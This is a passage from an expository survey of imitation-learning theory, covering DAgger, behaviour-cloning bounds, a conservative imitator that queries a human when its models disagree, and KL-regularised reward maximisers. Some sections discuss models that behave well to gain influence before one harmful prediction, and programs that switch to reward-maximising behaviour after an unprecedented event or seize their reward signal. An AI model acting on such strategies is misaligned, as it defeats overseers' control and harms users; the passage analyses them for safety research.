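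Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert during training. One trains a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for long tasks. A follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy on a record of the expert's actions. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in every situation that came up, adds the answers to the record and trains a new policy on all of it. After many rounds, the record includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

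The proof uses a result from online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and then incurs a loss. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the policy's disagreement with the expert in the situations that the policy itself reached. If the average loss over all rounds is low, at least one of the policies must agree closely with the expert in the situations it reaches.

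The resulting bound on the extra cost is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the lawyer could repair any bad reply within two messages, u would be about 2, and with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the main term would be 0.2. But if a bad reply can lose the client for good, u can be close to 100, which makes the main term about 10, no better than T²ε. So DAgger's advantage depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

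Li and Zhang found in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that an algorithm that picks one policy from the class per round cannot always achieve no regret when the loss counts wrong actions and no policy in the class matches the expert. The policy it picks also determines the situations it faces, and in their example every policy leads to situations where that policy is almost always wrong. An algorithm can avoid this by drawing a fresh policy from a weighted mixture at every step.

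### Cloning whole episodes

The 2010 bound suggested that behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's records without asking the expert anything further, must get worse quickly as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it need not if the training minimises log loss and the policy class contains the expert's policy.

Minimising log loss selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest joint probability. The environment's probabilities cancel here too, so the same policy also makes the complete recorded episodes most probable. Standard statistical results then bound the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete episodes. With n recorded episodes and |Π| policies in the class, this bound is proportional to ln|Π|/n. If the policies have equal prior weights, ln|Π| equals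 ln(1/w(true)).

The next step, for an expert who never acts at random, is to consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement may ruin the rest of the episode, but it cannot cost more than R, the largest total reward that an episode can bring. Foster and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

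8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the episode does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 recorded threads, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a thread that ends well, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether a thread has ten messages or ten thousand. This is compatible with the earlier example, which held the error rate per message fixed. Here, longer threads also supply more data, which lowers the limit on that rate.

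Length can still affect the shortfall indirectly. If every message can earn up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. If the policy for each step has to be learned separately, ln|Π| also grows with T. Foster and colleagues tested whether the shortfall grows with episode length. It did not for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did for a third task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which becomes more complex as the strings of brackets get longer.

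An expert who acts at random, like the lawyer, is harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many threads. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general, even one that can question the expert during training.

### When asking the expert helps

No interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class that contains the expert. In practice, though, learners that get the expert's answers about situations they reach themselves often do better than clones. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations.

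An expert's records can contain slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose intended action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. The learner has to do as well as the expert would without the noise. If it learns from records alone, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with their length, by a factor of 1/(1 − η) per step. If 5% of a lawyer's replies contain a slip, only about one 100-message thread in 170 is free of slips, and only about one 200-message thread in 28,500. An interactive learner can choose its own actions and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, so noise affects the expert's answers but not the situations the learner reaches. If the learner knows the level and type of noise, the number of episodes it needs grows at most with the square of their length.

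Sriraman and colleagues trained networks on long sums in modular arithmetic and on school mathematics problems. Interactive training clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and roughly matched it when the expert was not. This advantage matters for an assistant that should write what the lawyer would write without slips. If the assistant should copy the slips too, the noise is part of the policy, and the results of Foster and colleagues apply.

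The other explanation is that the learner may be too simple to represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can represent only the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each action if the expert then takes over. It proves that an interactive learner can match the expert's reward with this alone, and that a learner working from records cannot in general do so efficiently. In four simulated control tasks, the paper's method, OVI, kept performing well with networks much smaller than the expert's, while cloning and DAgger got worse.

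But matching the expert's reward is a different goal from imitation. In a synthetic test, OVI's reward approached the expert's while the distribution of its behaviour stayed as far from the expert's as at the start. An assistant trained this way might, by some measure, serve the clients as well as the lawyer does and still write letters the lawyer would never have written.

### Why these results need restarts

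In Foster and colleagues' formula, n is the number of independent episodes. A practice that the lawyer goes through only once counts as one episode. With n = 1, the formula limits the shortfall to about 85 times the largest possible loss. With only two candidate policies, the limit would still be 35 times that loss. Both limits are true but rule nothing out, because the shortfall can't exceed the largest possible loss anyway.

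The interactive methods also need restarts, and they let unfinished policies act in the world. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and in each round it runs its current policy through fresh episodes to collect new situations. OVI learns the task one step at a time, from the first step onward, and replays the beginning of the episode many times for each step.

The clients' threads cannot be treated as separate episodes because they are not independent. Clients talk to each other, and the lawyer changes with experience. A reply that ruins the practice also ends every later thread, so the learner cannot start again and apply what it learned. Like the earlier formal work on imitation, the results from 2024 and 2026 do not cover environments that cannot be reset.

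## An imitator that acts only where its models agree

Cohen and colleagues designed their conservative imitator for an environment that never resets. The imitator keeps several models of the human and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it queries the human. Its guarantees were the first for any imitator in such an environment.

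The idea of asking the demonstrator when models disagree was already established in experiments. Cohen and colleagues cite Menda and colleagues (2019), whose imitator defers to the demonstrator when a group of learned policies disagrees enough. Menda and colleagues found that this made the imitator more robust, but those experiments used environments that restart.

### One step by hand

At each step, the conservative imitator does four things:

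1. It computes every model's current weight from the human's own choices. Steps at which the imitator chose the action leave the weights unchanged.
2. It ranks the models by weight and selects the top set. The model in nth place belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α (alpha) times the sum of the n largest weights. The designer sets α in advance, somewhere between 0 and 1.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
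4. It draws an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, θ (theta), it queries.

Suppose α is 0.2 and an invitation reaches the lawyer's inbox when three models, C, D and E, have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Model | Weight | Weight divided by the sum of all weights at least as large | In the top set? | Probability of "accept" | Probability of "decline" |
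|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1/1 = 0.1 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest in the top set | | | | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The imitator accepts with probability 0.7, declines with probability 0.1 and asks the lawyer with probability 0.2. C and D jointly determine these probabilities, and the imitator never picks one model to follow.

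A query can also end in an acceptance. If D is the true model, the lawyer accepts 70% of the queried invitations, so the total probability of an acceptance is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is 1.2 times the lawyer's own rate. The next table repeats the calculation for each model that might be true.

| True model | "Accept": lawyer alone | "Accept": with the imitator | "Decline": lawyer alone | "Decline": with the imitator |
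|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

If the true model is in the top set, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the lawyer alone, or 1.2 times in this example. This is because the lowest probability that the top set gives an action can't exceed the true model's probability, and a query adds at most θ times the true model's probability. The bound no longer applies if the true model is outside the top set. For example, if E is the true model, acceptances become 3.7 times as likely.

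The lawyer's answers change the top set. If the lawyer declines this invitation, the weights of C, D and E become 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35, so all three models now qualify. The lowest probabilities fall to 0.2 for "accept" and 0.1 for "decline", so this surprising answer raises the query probability from 0.2 to 0.7.

If the lawyer instead accepts at the first three queries, D drops out and only C remains. With one model left, there can be no disagreement, so θ is zero from then on. The imitator learns only from queries, so the weights never change again. If D was the true model, the imitator will accept 90% of such invitations instead of 70% for as long as it runs, with no way to detect the error.

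### Why the lowest probability and not the average

For most invitations, it makes little difference whether an imitator uses the lowest probability or the average. The Bayesian mixture of C, D and E would accept with probability 0.77. The choice matters more for actions that the lawyer would never take. Suppose that C gives a 1% probability to sending a confidential file to the wrong client, and D gives it zero. The mixture of the two would still send the file occasionally, but the conservative imitator never would, because any model in the top set can block an action by giving it zero probability.

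*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a program that maximises a reward while a limit on KL divergence keeps it close to a Bayesian imitator of trusted humans. The imitator must give some probability to actions those humans would never take, because its data can't rule them out. The paper proves that this lets the program switch, in new situations, to a nearly reward-maximising policy with only a small increase in KL divergence, even if no human would behave that way. Replacing the Bayesian imitator with the conservative one avoids this, although the paper calls the conservative imitator intractable.

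Taking the minimum also helps with late errors, which the bound on a mixture's total error does not rule out. Suppose a false model has predicted the lawyer perfectly for ten years and then gives a different forecast for one message. If the true model is also in the top set, the two disagree on that message, and the imitator is likely to query. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one of its authors says that queries become infrequent but remain well timed. The worry there is about models that behave well to gain influence and then deliberately make one harmful prediction, but the imitator's defence is the same whether or not the error is deliberate.

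### Setting alpha

Everything so far depends on the true model being in the top set. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues limits the risk that it ever leaves:

probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w(true)

The guarantee covers all steps of the infinite run at once. If α is a thousandth of the true model's prior weight, the true model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying in the top set forever.

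The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight. In the earlier example with two invitation models, if A is true and has a weight of 0.25, the inverse is 4. If the imitator queries, the lawyer accepts with probability 0.8, which raises A's weight to 0.4 and lowers the inverse to 2.5. The lawyer declines with probability 0.2, which lowers A's weight to 0.1 and raises the inverse to 10. The average is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, the same as the starting value. The inverse does not change at steps without a query.

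The inverse therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games. A gambler who starts with $4 and never goes into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $400. Likewise, if the true model's weight starts at 0.25, so that its inverse is 4, the weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.0025, where its inverse is 400. In general, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to α is at most α/w(true). A model whose weight is at least α is always in the top set, because the sum in the selection rule never exceeds 1.

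The argument still holds when the imitator itself decides when to query, because it decides before it sees the answer. But the argument holds only if the weights depend on the lawyer's choices alone, so it would fail for an assistant prone to self-delusion.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same top set to bound the probability of harm. It proves that if α is below δ × w(true), where δ is the tolerated failure probability, the true model stays in the top set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It takes the highest probability of harm that any model in the set gives, instead of the lowest probability of an action. While the true model is in the set, the real probability of harm can't exceed that figure.

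A smaller α makes the top set larger, which lowers the minimum probabilities and raises the number of queries. The top set contains at most 1/α models (five when α = 0.2), because the nth-largest weight is at most 1/n of the sum of the n largest weights.

Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w(true). The designer can't know w(true) without knowing the true policy, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it, so the designer has to guess. In the discussion of their post, one of them adds that this is the only guess needed. The designer doesn't have to list the possible traps or estimate how likely the human is to fall into each one.

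Another participant in that discussion gives an example in which a bad guess is disastrous. There are 10 billion models of equal prior weight, and all the false ones predict the human correctly until the same moment, when they all predict the same catastrophic action. If α is 1/10,000, the top set holds only 10,000 of the tied models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them. These models agree, so the imitator takes the action without querying the human. If α is below one in 10 billion, the top set includes every model, and the true model's disagreement triggers a query that prevents the catastrophe.

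### How often the imitator asks

Theorem 1 limits the imitator's queries. The expected sum of θ³ over all steps, without end, is at most

Q = (number of possible actions) × (24/w(true) + 12) / α³

This holds whether or not the true model stays in the top set, so an imitator that has settled on a false model also stops querying the human.

Because the sum is finite, the query probability tends to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run. The expected number of queries would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million, and would keep growing. The share of messages the lawyer has to answer would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%.

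The limit is very high. With two actions, a w(true) of 1/1,000 and an α of one in a million, Q is 4.8 × 10^22. For the same prior weight, the mixture's total prediction error is at most 6.9. If the designer keeps α at a fixed fraction of w(true), Q grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w(true). Each extra bit in the description of the lawyer's policy then multiplies Q by about 16 but adds only 0.69 to the mixture's limit.

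Some of this growth is unavoidable for this imitator. In the example with 1,000 equally weighted models, suppose the lawyer in fact accepts every invitation and each false model predicts a first refusal at a different invitation. With an α of one in a million, all 1,000 models start in the top set. At each of the first 999 invitations, one remaining model predicts a refusal with certainty and the others predict an acceptance. The lowest probability given to each action is therefore zero, so the imitator queries all 999 times and never after that. The sum of the cubes is 999, which is proportional to 1/w(true), not to its logarithm. Because of these queries, the imitator never sends a reply that the lawyer would not have sent. How many queries a realistic class of models would require is disputed.

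### Why the theorem adds up cubes

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with a learner that sees every choice the human makes. Poland and Hutter had already shown that the total KL divergence for the more careful of their two single-model learners is at most 1/w(true) + ln(1/w(true)). Cohen and colleagues extend this to a weighted average over the n most credible models and show that its total squared error is at most 6/w(true) + 3 for any n.

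The bound on the full mixture's total error is logarithmic because its forecasts all come from one probability distribution over sequences. Forecasts that average the top n models don't come from a single distribution, since models enter and leave the top n as data arrive. If the learner assigns each possible continuation a probability using the n models that would be best after it, these probabilities can add up to more than 1. The expected total excess over the whole run is at most 1/w(true), and this term dominates the error bound for the top-n learner.

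The next step uses the averages to bound the error of a single model. In the example with C, D and E, the top model alone gives "accept" a probability of 0.9, and the average over the top two gives it (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.9, or 0.833. D has a third of the weight in that average, so its forecast is 3 × 0.833 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.7. If 0.9 and 0.833 are both within 0.01 of the true probability, D's forecast must be within 0.05 of it.

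The smaller a model's share of the average, the more its own error can exceed the error of the averages. Every model in the top set has a share of at least α, so its error can be up to about 2/α times as large. The proof squares the errors, which contributes a factor of 1/α². Summing over as many as 1/α models contributes another factor of 1/α, and together these factors produce the α³ in the theorem.

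If every model in the top set is close to the truth, the models are also close to each other and θ is small. For a learner that sees every choice, the proof shows that the expected sum of θ² is at most Q.

The imitator, however, sees the human's choice only when it queries. Without a query, the models' forecasts aren't tested, so models can disagree about many messages without losing weight. If θ is 0.1 at some step, the imitator gets an answer only one time in ten. The proof can therefore count only a tenth of that step's squared disagreement, 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. In general, it multiplies θ² by θ, the probability of an answer, so the sum contains cubes instead of squares.

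This weakens the guarantee. The expected number of steps with θ above 0.1 would be at most 100 × Q if the imitator could see every choice, but the limit is 1,000 × Q when it sees answers only at queries.

Cohen and colleagues call their route to the proof circuitous and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved. In the post about their paper, they write that they expect much tighter bounds are possible.

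### From similar choices to similar events

Theorem 3 limits the difference between the imitator's choices and the human's. At each step, take the gap between the probability that the imitator picks an action itself and the probability that the human would pick it, and add up these gaps over all actions. On runs where the true model stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most

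Q / (1 − α/w(true))

This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. If D is the true model in the worked example, the gap is 0 for "accept" and 0.2 for "decline", and the total of 0.2 equals the query probability θ. The total gap always equals θ while the true model is in the top set, because none of the imitator's probabilities then exceeds the true one, and θ is the amount by which the imitator's probabilities fall short of 1. Dividing by 1 − α/w(true) accounts for excluding the runs on which the true model drops out of the top set.

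The theorem requires α to be smaller than w(true). It compares the imitator and the lawyer in the situations that the imitator reaches, which the bound on a mixture does not do. If one of the assistant's letters starts a quarrel, its models will probably disagree about how the lawyer would handle it, and the assistant will ask the lawyer.

Since small differences early on can still lead to very different events, Theorem 4 compares complete histories. It takes the distribution over everything done and observed in the first t steps with the imitator in place, and the corresponding distribution with the human acting throughout. Restricted to runs where the true model stays in the top set, the KL divergence between them is at most

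Q^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(true))² − ln(1 − α/w(true))

The power of two thirds arises because only the sum of the cubes of θ has a limit. No action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as with the human alone, so the KL divergence at one step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. For a given sum of cubes, the sum of θ over t steps is largest when θ is the same at every step. For example, if the cubes add up to 8 over 1,000 steps, θ adds up to at most 200, which happens when θ is always 0.2. In general, the maximum is t^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of the cubes.

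The divergence may thus grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps. Multiplying the number of steps by eight multiplies the main term by only four, and the divergence per step tends to zero.

In Theorem 4 the imitator's distribution comes first in the divergence, whereas the human's comes first in the bound for the mixture. The divergence would therefore be infinite if the imitator could cause something that could never happen with the human in charge. The theorem rules this out while the true model is in the top set, but some things that the human would have done may never occur. Cohen and colleagues use the same factor of 1 + θ in their fifth theorem, which concerns events that are unlikely under the human.

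With the earlier values of 1/1,000 for w(true) and one in a million for α, Theorem 4 has no effect in practice. The query probability is never above 1, so even without the theorem, the divergence can't grow by more than about ln 2, or 0.69, per step. The theorem's limit falls below this trivial one only after about 10^23 steps.

### Fairness

Theorem 4 also requires the environment and the demonstrator to be fair. An environment is fair if its responses depend on which actions occurred but not on whether the human or the imitator chose them. A demonstrator is fair if their choices do not depend on who chose the earlier actions. Theorems 1 to 3 do not need this condition, since a candidate policy may depend on the record of queries.

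Without fairness, we can't expect events to unfold as they would have under the human. If clients answer the same letter differently when they know that a program wrote it, even a program that imitates the lawyer's letters perfectly will end up with a different correspondence. Cohen and colleagues question what imitation would achieve in such a case.

The condition could easily fail in a real inbox. An assistant may reply within seconds at three in the morning, while a message it passes on waits until the lawyer is at work. Clients could learn to tell which replies are automatic, and they would know if the firm labelled them. The lawyer's answers may also change, because someone who answers only one message in a hundred may forget details of a case that they would have remembered when handling every message.

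A commenter on the post raises the related objection that an action by the user and the same action by the AI are not physically identical, and that someone might exploit the difference in an attack. A designer can remove some differences, for instance by delaying every reply by a realistic amount. Hiding from clients that a program wrote the letter would also help with fairness, but it may be dishonest.

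### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of the travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. For each request, the agent decides separately whether the restaurant should have each of four features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a setting that looks good on Instagram. For each of the three clients and each feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of the agent is a list of these twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, models, including the true one.

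At each step, the first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4, and each of the others with probability 1/16. Otherwise nobody asks, and the imitator has no reason to query because all the models agree that there is nothing to do. A client quits when the recommendations stop matching their taste, meaning that some other list of four probabilities makes the past recommendations more than 100 times as likely as the right list does. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star quits after a single recommendation without one.

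With α set to 10^−14, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries over 32,768 steps, across 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. About three eighths of the steps (12,288) involve a request, so the agent had to answer only about 4% of the requests.

If all models start with the same weight, the imitator asks about nearly everything at first. For any combination that contains a "no", some model gives that "no" a probability of zero, so the combination's minimum probability across the models is also zero. Only the combination of four "yes" answers has a positive minimum, (1/3)^4 = 1/81, so the imitator queries on the first request with probability 80/81.

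The paper prints the weights after 1,000 steps of one run, and they imply that the agent had answered 44 queries about the second client by then. For this client, the models in the top set still assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one combination (a star and a good setting, but neither vegetarian dishes nor local specialities). The most credible model assigned it 0.22, and the imitator used 0.11. The same calculation for all 16 combinations gives a query probability of about 0.63 for the client's next request.

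The total number of queries is close to a simple estimate. When the imitator has to tell a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3, each yes-or-no answer doubles or halves the odds. Two answers in three favour the truth, so the odds double once every three answers on average. A false model leaves the top set when the odds against it reach about 10^14 to 1, which takes 46.5 doublings, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for all three. The remaining queries may come from chance and from the imitator continuing to ask until it has settled the slowest of a client's four features.

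Theorem 1 permits far more. There are 17 possible actions (the 16 combinations and doing nothing), and with equal prior weights w(true) is 1/531,441. The limit on the expected sum of θ³ is then

17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42 ≈ 2.2 × 10^50

In a run of 32,768 steps, that sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator queries at every step. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain this experiment, and the low number of queries is not evidence that the bound is tight. But Theorem 2 guarantees that, in this experiment, the true model leaves the top set with a probability of at most 5.3 in a billion.

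Part of the gap arises because the proof allows for up to 1/α models in the top set, or 10^14 here, although the class contains only 531,441. Using the actual number lowers the limit to about 10^42. Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor of 1/α², which allows for models whose errors are far larger than those of the averages, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1.

The number of queries in the simple estimate depends on the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's limit depends on the cube of 1/α. If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that the true model drops out, α can be about 1.9 × 10^−9. The estimate then falls from 420 queries to about 260, and the theorem's limit from 2.2 × 10^50 to about 3 × 10^34.

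The travel agent is also an easy case. Each answer about a client tests every model, and four features are independent, so the imitator can discard false models in large groups. In the example of the 1,000 models that predict a refusal at different invitations, each answer eliminates only one. A class rich enough to contain a real lawyer's policy would include models of both kinds, and the experiment doesn't show how many queries the imitator would then need.

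## Whether unlikely events stay unlikely

An imitator that is close to the human on average may still do things the human would almost never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that such events need the strictest guarantee. People often accept 10% risks, but they keep devastating events below 1%, and an event they allow only once in a billion times may be worse still. A rise from one in a billion to 1% is therefore much more alarming than a rise from 1% to 2%. Earlier results on imitation give the two rises almost equal weight because they assume losses have a fixed maximum.

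In the lawyer's inbox, an event of this kind might be sending a client's confidential file to the opposing side.

### What a small average error allows

The ordinary mixture gives weak protection against rare events, even when the learner can start again many times. Suppose the lawyer's threads are separate episodes, and an assistant watches the lawyer handle n of them. Before each thread, the assistant could take over by drawing one model at random, with the current weights as probabilities, and following it to the end of the thread. The KL divergence between the lawyer's distribution over complete threads and the assistant's, summed over all n threads, is at most ln(1/w(true)), so the average per thread is at most ln(1/w(true))/n. With a prior weight of 1/1,000 on the true model and 6,900 threads, that bound is about 0.001.

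By Pinsker's inequality, an event's probability under two distributions can differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence, which is 0.022 here. For an event the lawyer almost never causes, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit of about 0.001. Both limits are additive, so they allow roughly the same increase for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-a-million event. A file that the lawyer would send once in a billion threads could therefore go out once in a thousand, a millionfold increase. An assistant that gives this event a probability of 0.001, and is otherwise exactly right, has a KL divergence of only 0.001.

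More data lowers the limit slowly. The lawyer would have to handle about a billion threads to guarantee that the event's probability stays below one in a hundred million.

### A factor at every step

The conservative imitator has a multiplicative limit. While the true model is in the top set, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as with the human alone, where θ is the query probability at that step. If the environment and the human are fair, the clients' responses have the same probabilities in both cases, so only these factors matter, and they multiply:

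probability of a history with the imitator ≤ (1 + θ₁) × (1 + θ₂) × … × (1 + θₜ) × its probability with the human

If θ is 0.01 at each of 100 messages, the factors multiply to 2.7, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion event stays below three in a billion. If θ is 0.2 at each message, they multiply to 83 million, and the probability of the same event could reach 8%.

Queries raise the limit because a rare action can then happen in two ways: the imitator can take it, or the imitator can query the human, who then takes it. Suppose two models both give sending the file a probability of 0.001, but one is otherwise sure that the lawyer will accept an invitation and the other that the lawyer will decline. The lowest probability either model gives is 0 for accepting, 0 for declining and 0.001 for sending the file, so the imitator sends the file itself with probability 0.001 and queries the lawyer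 with probability 0.999. If queried, the lawyer sends the file with probability 0.001. The total probability of sending the file is 0.001999, almost twice the lawyer's own rate.

### Theorem 5 in numbers

To turn the product into a guarantee, Cohen and colleagues need a limit on the query probabilities. Theorem 1 limits only the expected sum of their cubes, to the quantity Q, and this expectation covers all runs. A rare event might happen only in unusual runs where the imitator queries far more than normal. If the event has probability p with the imitator in place, the expected sum of cubes within those runs can be as high as Q/p. The sum of the query probabilities over t steps can then reach t^(2/3) × (Q/p)^(1/3), and the product of the factors can reach e to that power. Therefore:

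probability of the event with the human ≥ p × e^(−(t²Q/p)^(1/3))

Here p counts only runs in which the true model stays in the top set. Theorem 5 solves this inequality for p. For events that are extremely unlikely under the human, with probability P, the result is roughly

p ≤ t²Q / (ln(1/P))³

So as P tends to zero, p does too, though very slowly.

Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model has a prior weight of 1/1,000, α is 1/100,000 and the run lasts 1,000 steps. Q is then 4.8 × 10^19. For the theorem to guarantee that an event's probability stays below 1%, the event's probability when the human acts must be below about e^(−1.7 billion), which is a decimal point followed by about 730 million zeros. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.001% makes the exponent ten times as large.

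A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. The query probability is never above 1, so no factor is above 2, and 1,000 factors multiply to at most 2^1000, or about 10^301. So even without the theorem, any event with a probability below 10^−303 under the human stays below 1%. Theorem 5 improves on this bound only for runs longer than about 10^22 steps.

Giving the learner a better prior doesn't relax this requirement much. If the true model starts with a prior probability of 1/2 and α is 0.01, the human's probability of causing an event must still be below about e^(−229,000) for the theorem to guarantee that the learner's probability stays under 1% over 1,000 steps.

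The large value of Q is only part of the problem. In the simulation of the travel agent, the imitator made about 487 queries. Even if it had made each one with certainty, the factors would multiply to 2^487, or about 10^146, and spreading the same number of expected queries over more steps would raise the product. To usefully limit rare events over a whole run, the query probabilities must sum to around 10 or 20. For example, keeping the probability of a one-in-a-billion event below 1% requires a product of at most 10 million, and a sum of 16 guarantees this.

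However, the count can start at a later time, because given everything that has happened so far, only the remaining factors affect the probability of later events. If the remaining query probabilities add up to at most 0.1 on every possible continuation, no later event becomes more than 1.11 times as likely as it would be if the human took over now. Theorem 1 implies that queries become rarer, but it doesn't specify when the sum of the remaining query probabilities will be this small.

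### Events the human never causes

If an event has probability zero when the human acts, multiplying that probability by any of the factors still gives zero, as long as the true model is in the top set. This is the most useful part of the guarantee, and it doesn't depend on Q.

The true model drops out of the top set with probability at most α/w(true), which must be added to every bound on a rare event. In the numerical example this term is 1%, so the total bound is 1% even for an impossible event and 2% for an event that Theorem 5 keeps below 1%. The multiplicative guarantee therefore includes an additive term, which the designer can reduce by lowering α.

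For example, the simulated travel agent never recommends an unstarred restaurant to a client who always wants a star. The imitator could do so only if the true model left the top set, which has a probability of at most 5.3 in a billion. Theorem 5 gives no useful bound for clients whose tastes vary.

A real lawyer's probabilities may never be exactly zero. Suppose the lawyer mistypes an address and sends a file to the wrong person once in a million messages. If every model in the top set gives this mistake some probability, the imitator will repeat it, at up to 1 + θ times the lawyer's rate. But the class may also include a model that matches the lawyer except that it never makes this mistake. The data slightly favour that model until the lawyer makes the mistake in answer to a query. While that model remains in the top set, the imitator never makes the mistake, so it can happen only when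 the lawyer answers a query.

### When a program searches for reward

The imitator discussed so far gains nothing from a rare event, but that changes if a developer uses it to restrain a program that maximises a reward. Developers usually do this by limiting the KL divergence between the program's behaviour and a base policy, typically a model that predicts human behaviour. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all the leading language models of 2024 were trained with this kind of restraint.

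The program's distribution comes first in this divergence and the base policy's second. As in Theorem 4, this is the safer order, because if the base policy were the human, impossible events would stay impossible.

But training a predictor only makes the divergence from human to predictor small. Even if the divergence from program to predictor is also small, the divergence from program to human can be large. Suppose the lawyer would never send the file, the predictor gives sending it a probability of 0.001, and the reward-seeking program copies the predictor exactly. The divergence is about 0.001 from lawyer to predictor and zero from program to predictor, but it is infinite from program to lawyer because the program might send the file and the lawyer never would.

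The program can also raise that probability. If the base gives an event probability q, making it certain requires ln(1/q) nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is 6.9 nats when q is 0.001. The table shows how likely a program can make an event under different limits for the whole run. It compares a perfect base, which gives the event the human's own probability of one in a billion, with a mixture that gives it one in a thousand.

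| KL limit, in nats | Highest probability with the human as base | Highest probability with the mixture as base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 22% |
| 10 | 52% | 100% |
| 20 | 97% | 100% |

So even a perfect base rules out only what the human would never do, and it keeps very unlikely events unlikely only if the limit is tight.

Limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability, would be worse. The limit is additive, so a program allowed a distance of 0.01 could give a 1% probability to a plan that the base would never follow. The paper proves that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the base is the human.

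### The first time something happens

The paper's main theorem concerns a mixture over all computable policies. It considers an unprecedented event E, such as the first message in Portuguese. Once E happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose divergence from the mixture, in bits, is at most

d + K(reward) + K(E) + K(target)

Here d is a constant for the code that searches for good actions, and K(reward) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward and the event E. The last term describes a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must get. According to the paper, this term is harder to interpret, but a suitable choice of target can shorten it.

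For every program in the mixture, the proof considers a copy with an added instruction to behave as before until E happens and then maximise the reward. If the instruction is 50 bits long, each altered copy has at least 2^−50 of the original's prior weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the altered copies together have at least 2^−50 of the posterior weight, so the mixture gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^−50. The penalty for switching to that behaviour is therefore at most 50 bits, or 35 nats.

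The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. Ten more years of the lawyer's letters would leave fewer simple events unprecedented, but they wouldn't give the mixture any evidence about what the lawyer does after the first message in Portuguese. The program can also imitate the mixture, using none of its allowance, until a convenient event occurs, and then use all of it.

Simple new events never run out. For example, the ten-millionth message is unprecedented when it arrives, and "the history has ten million messages" is a short description. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this with the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

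The theorem shows that a policy can stay within the limit and still get nearly the maximum reward. Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. If a program could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, the limit would do little to stop it.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

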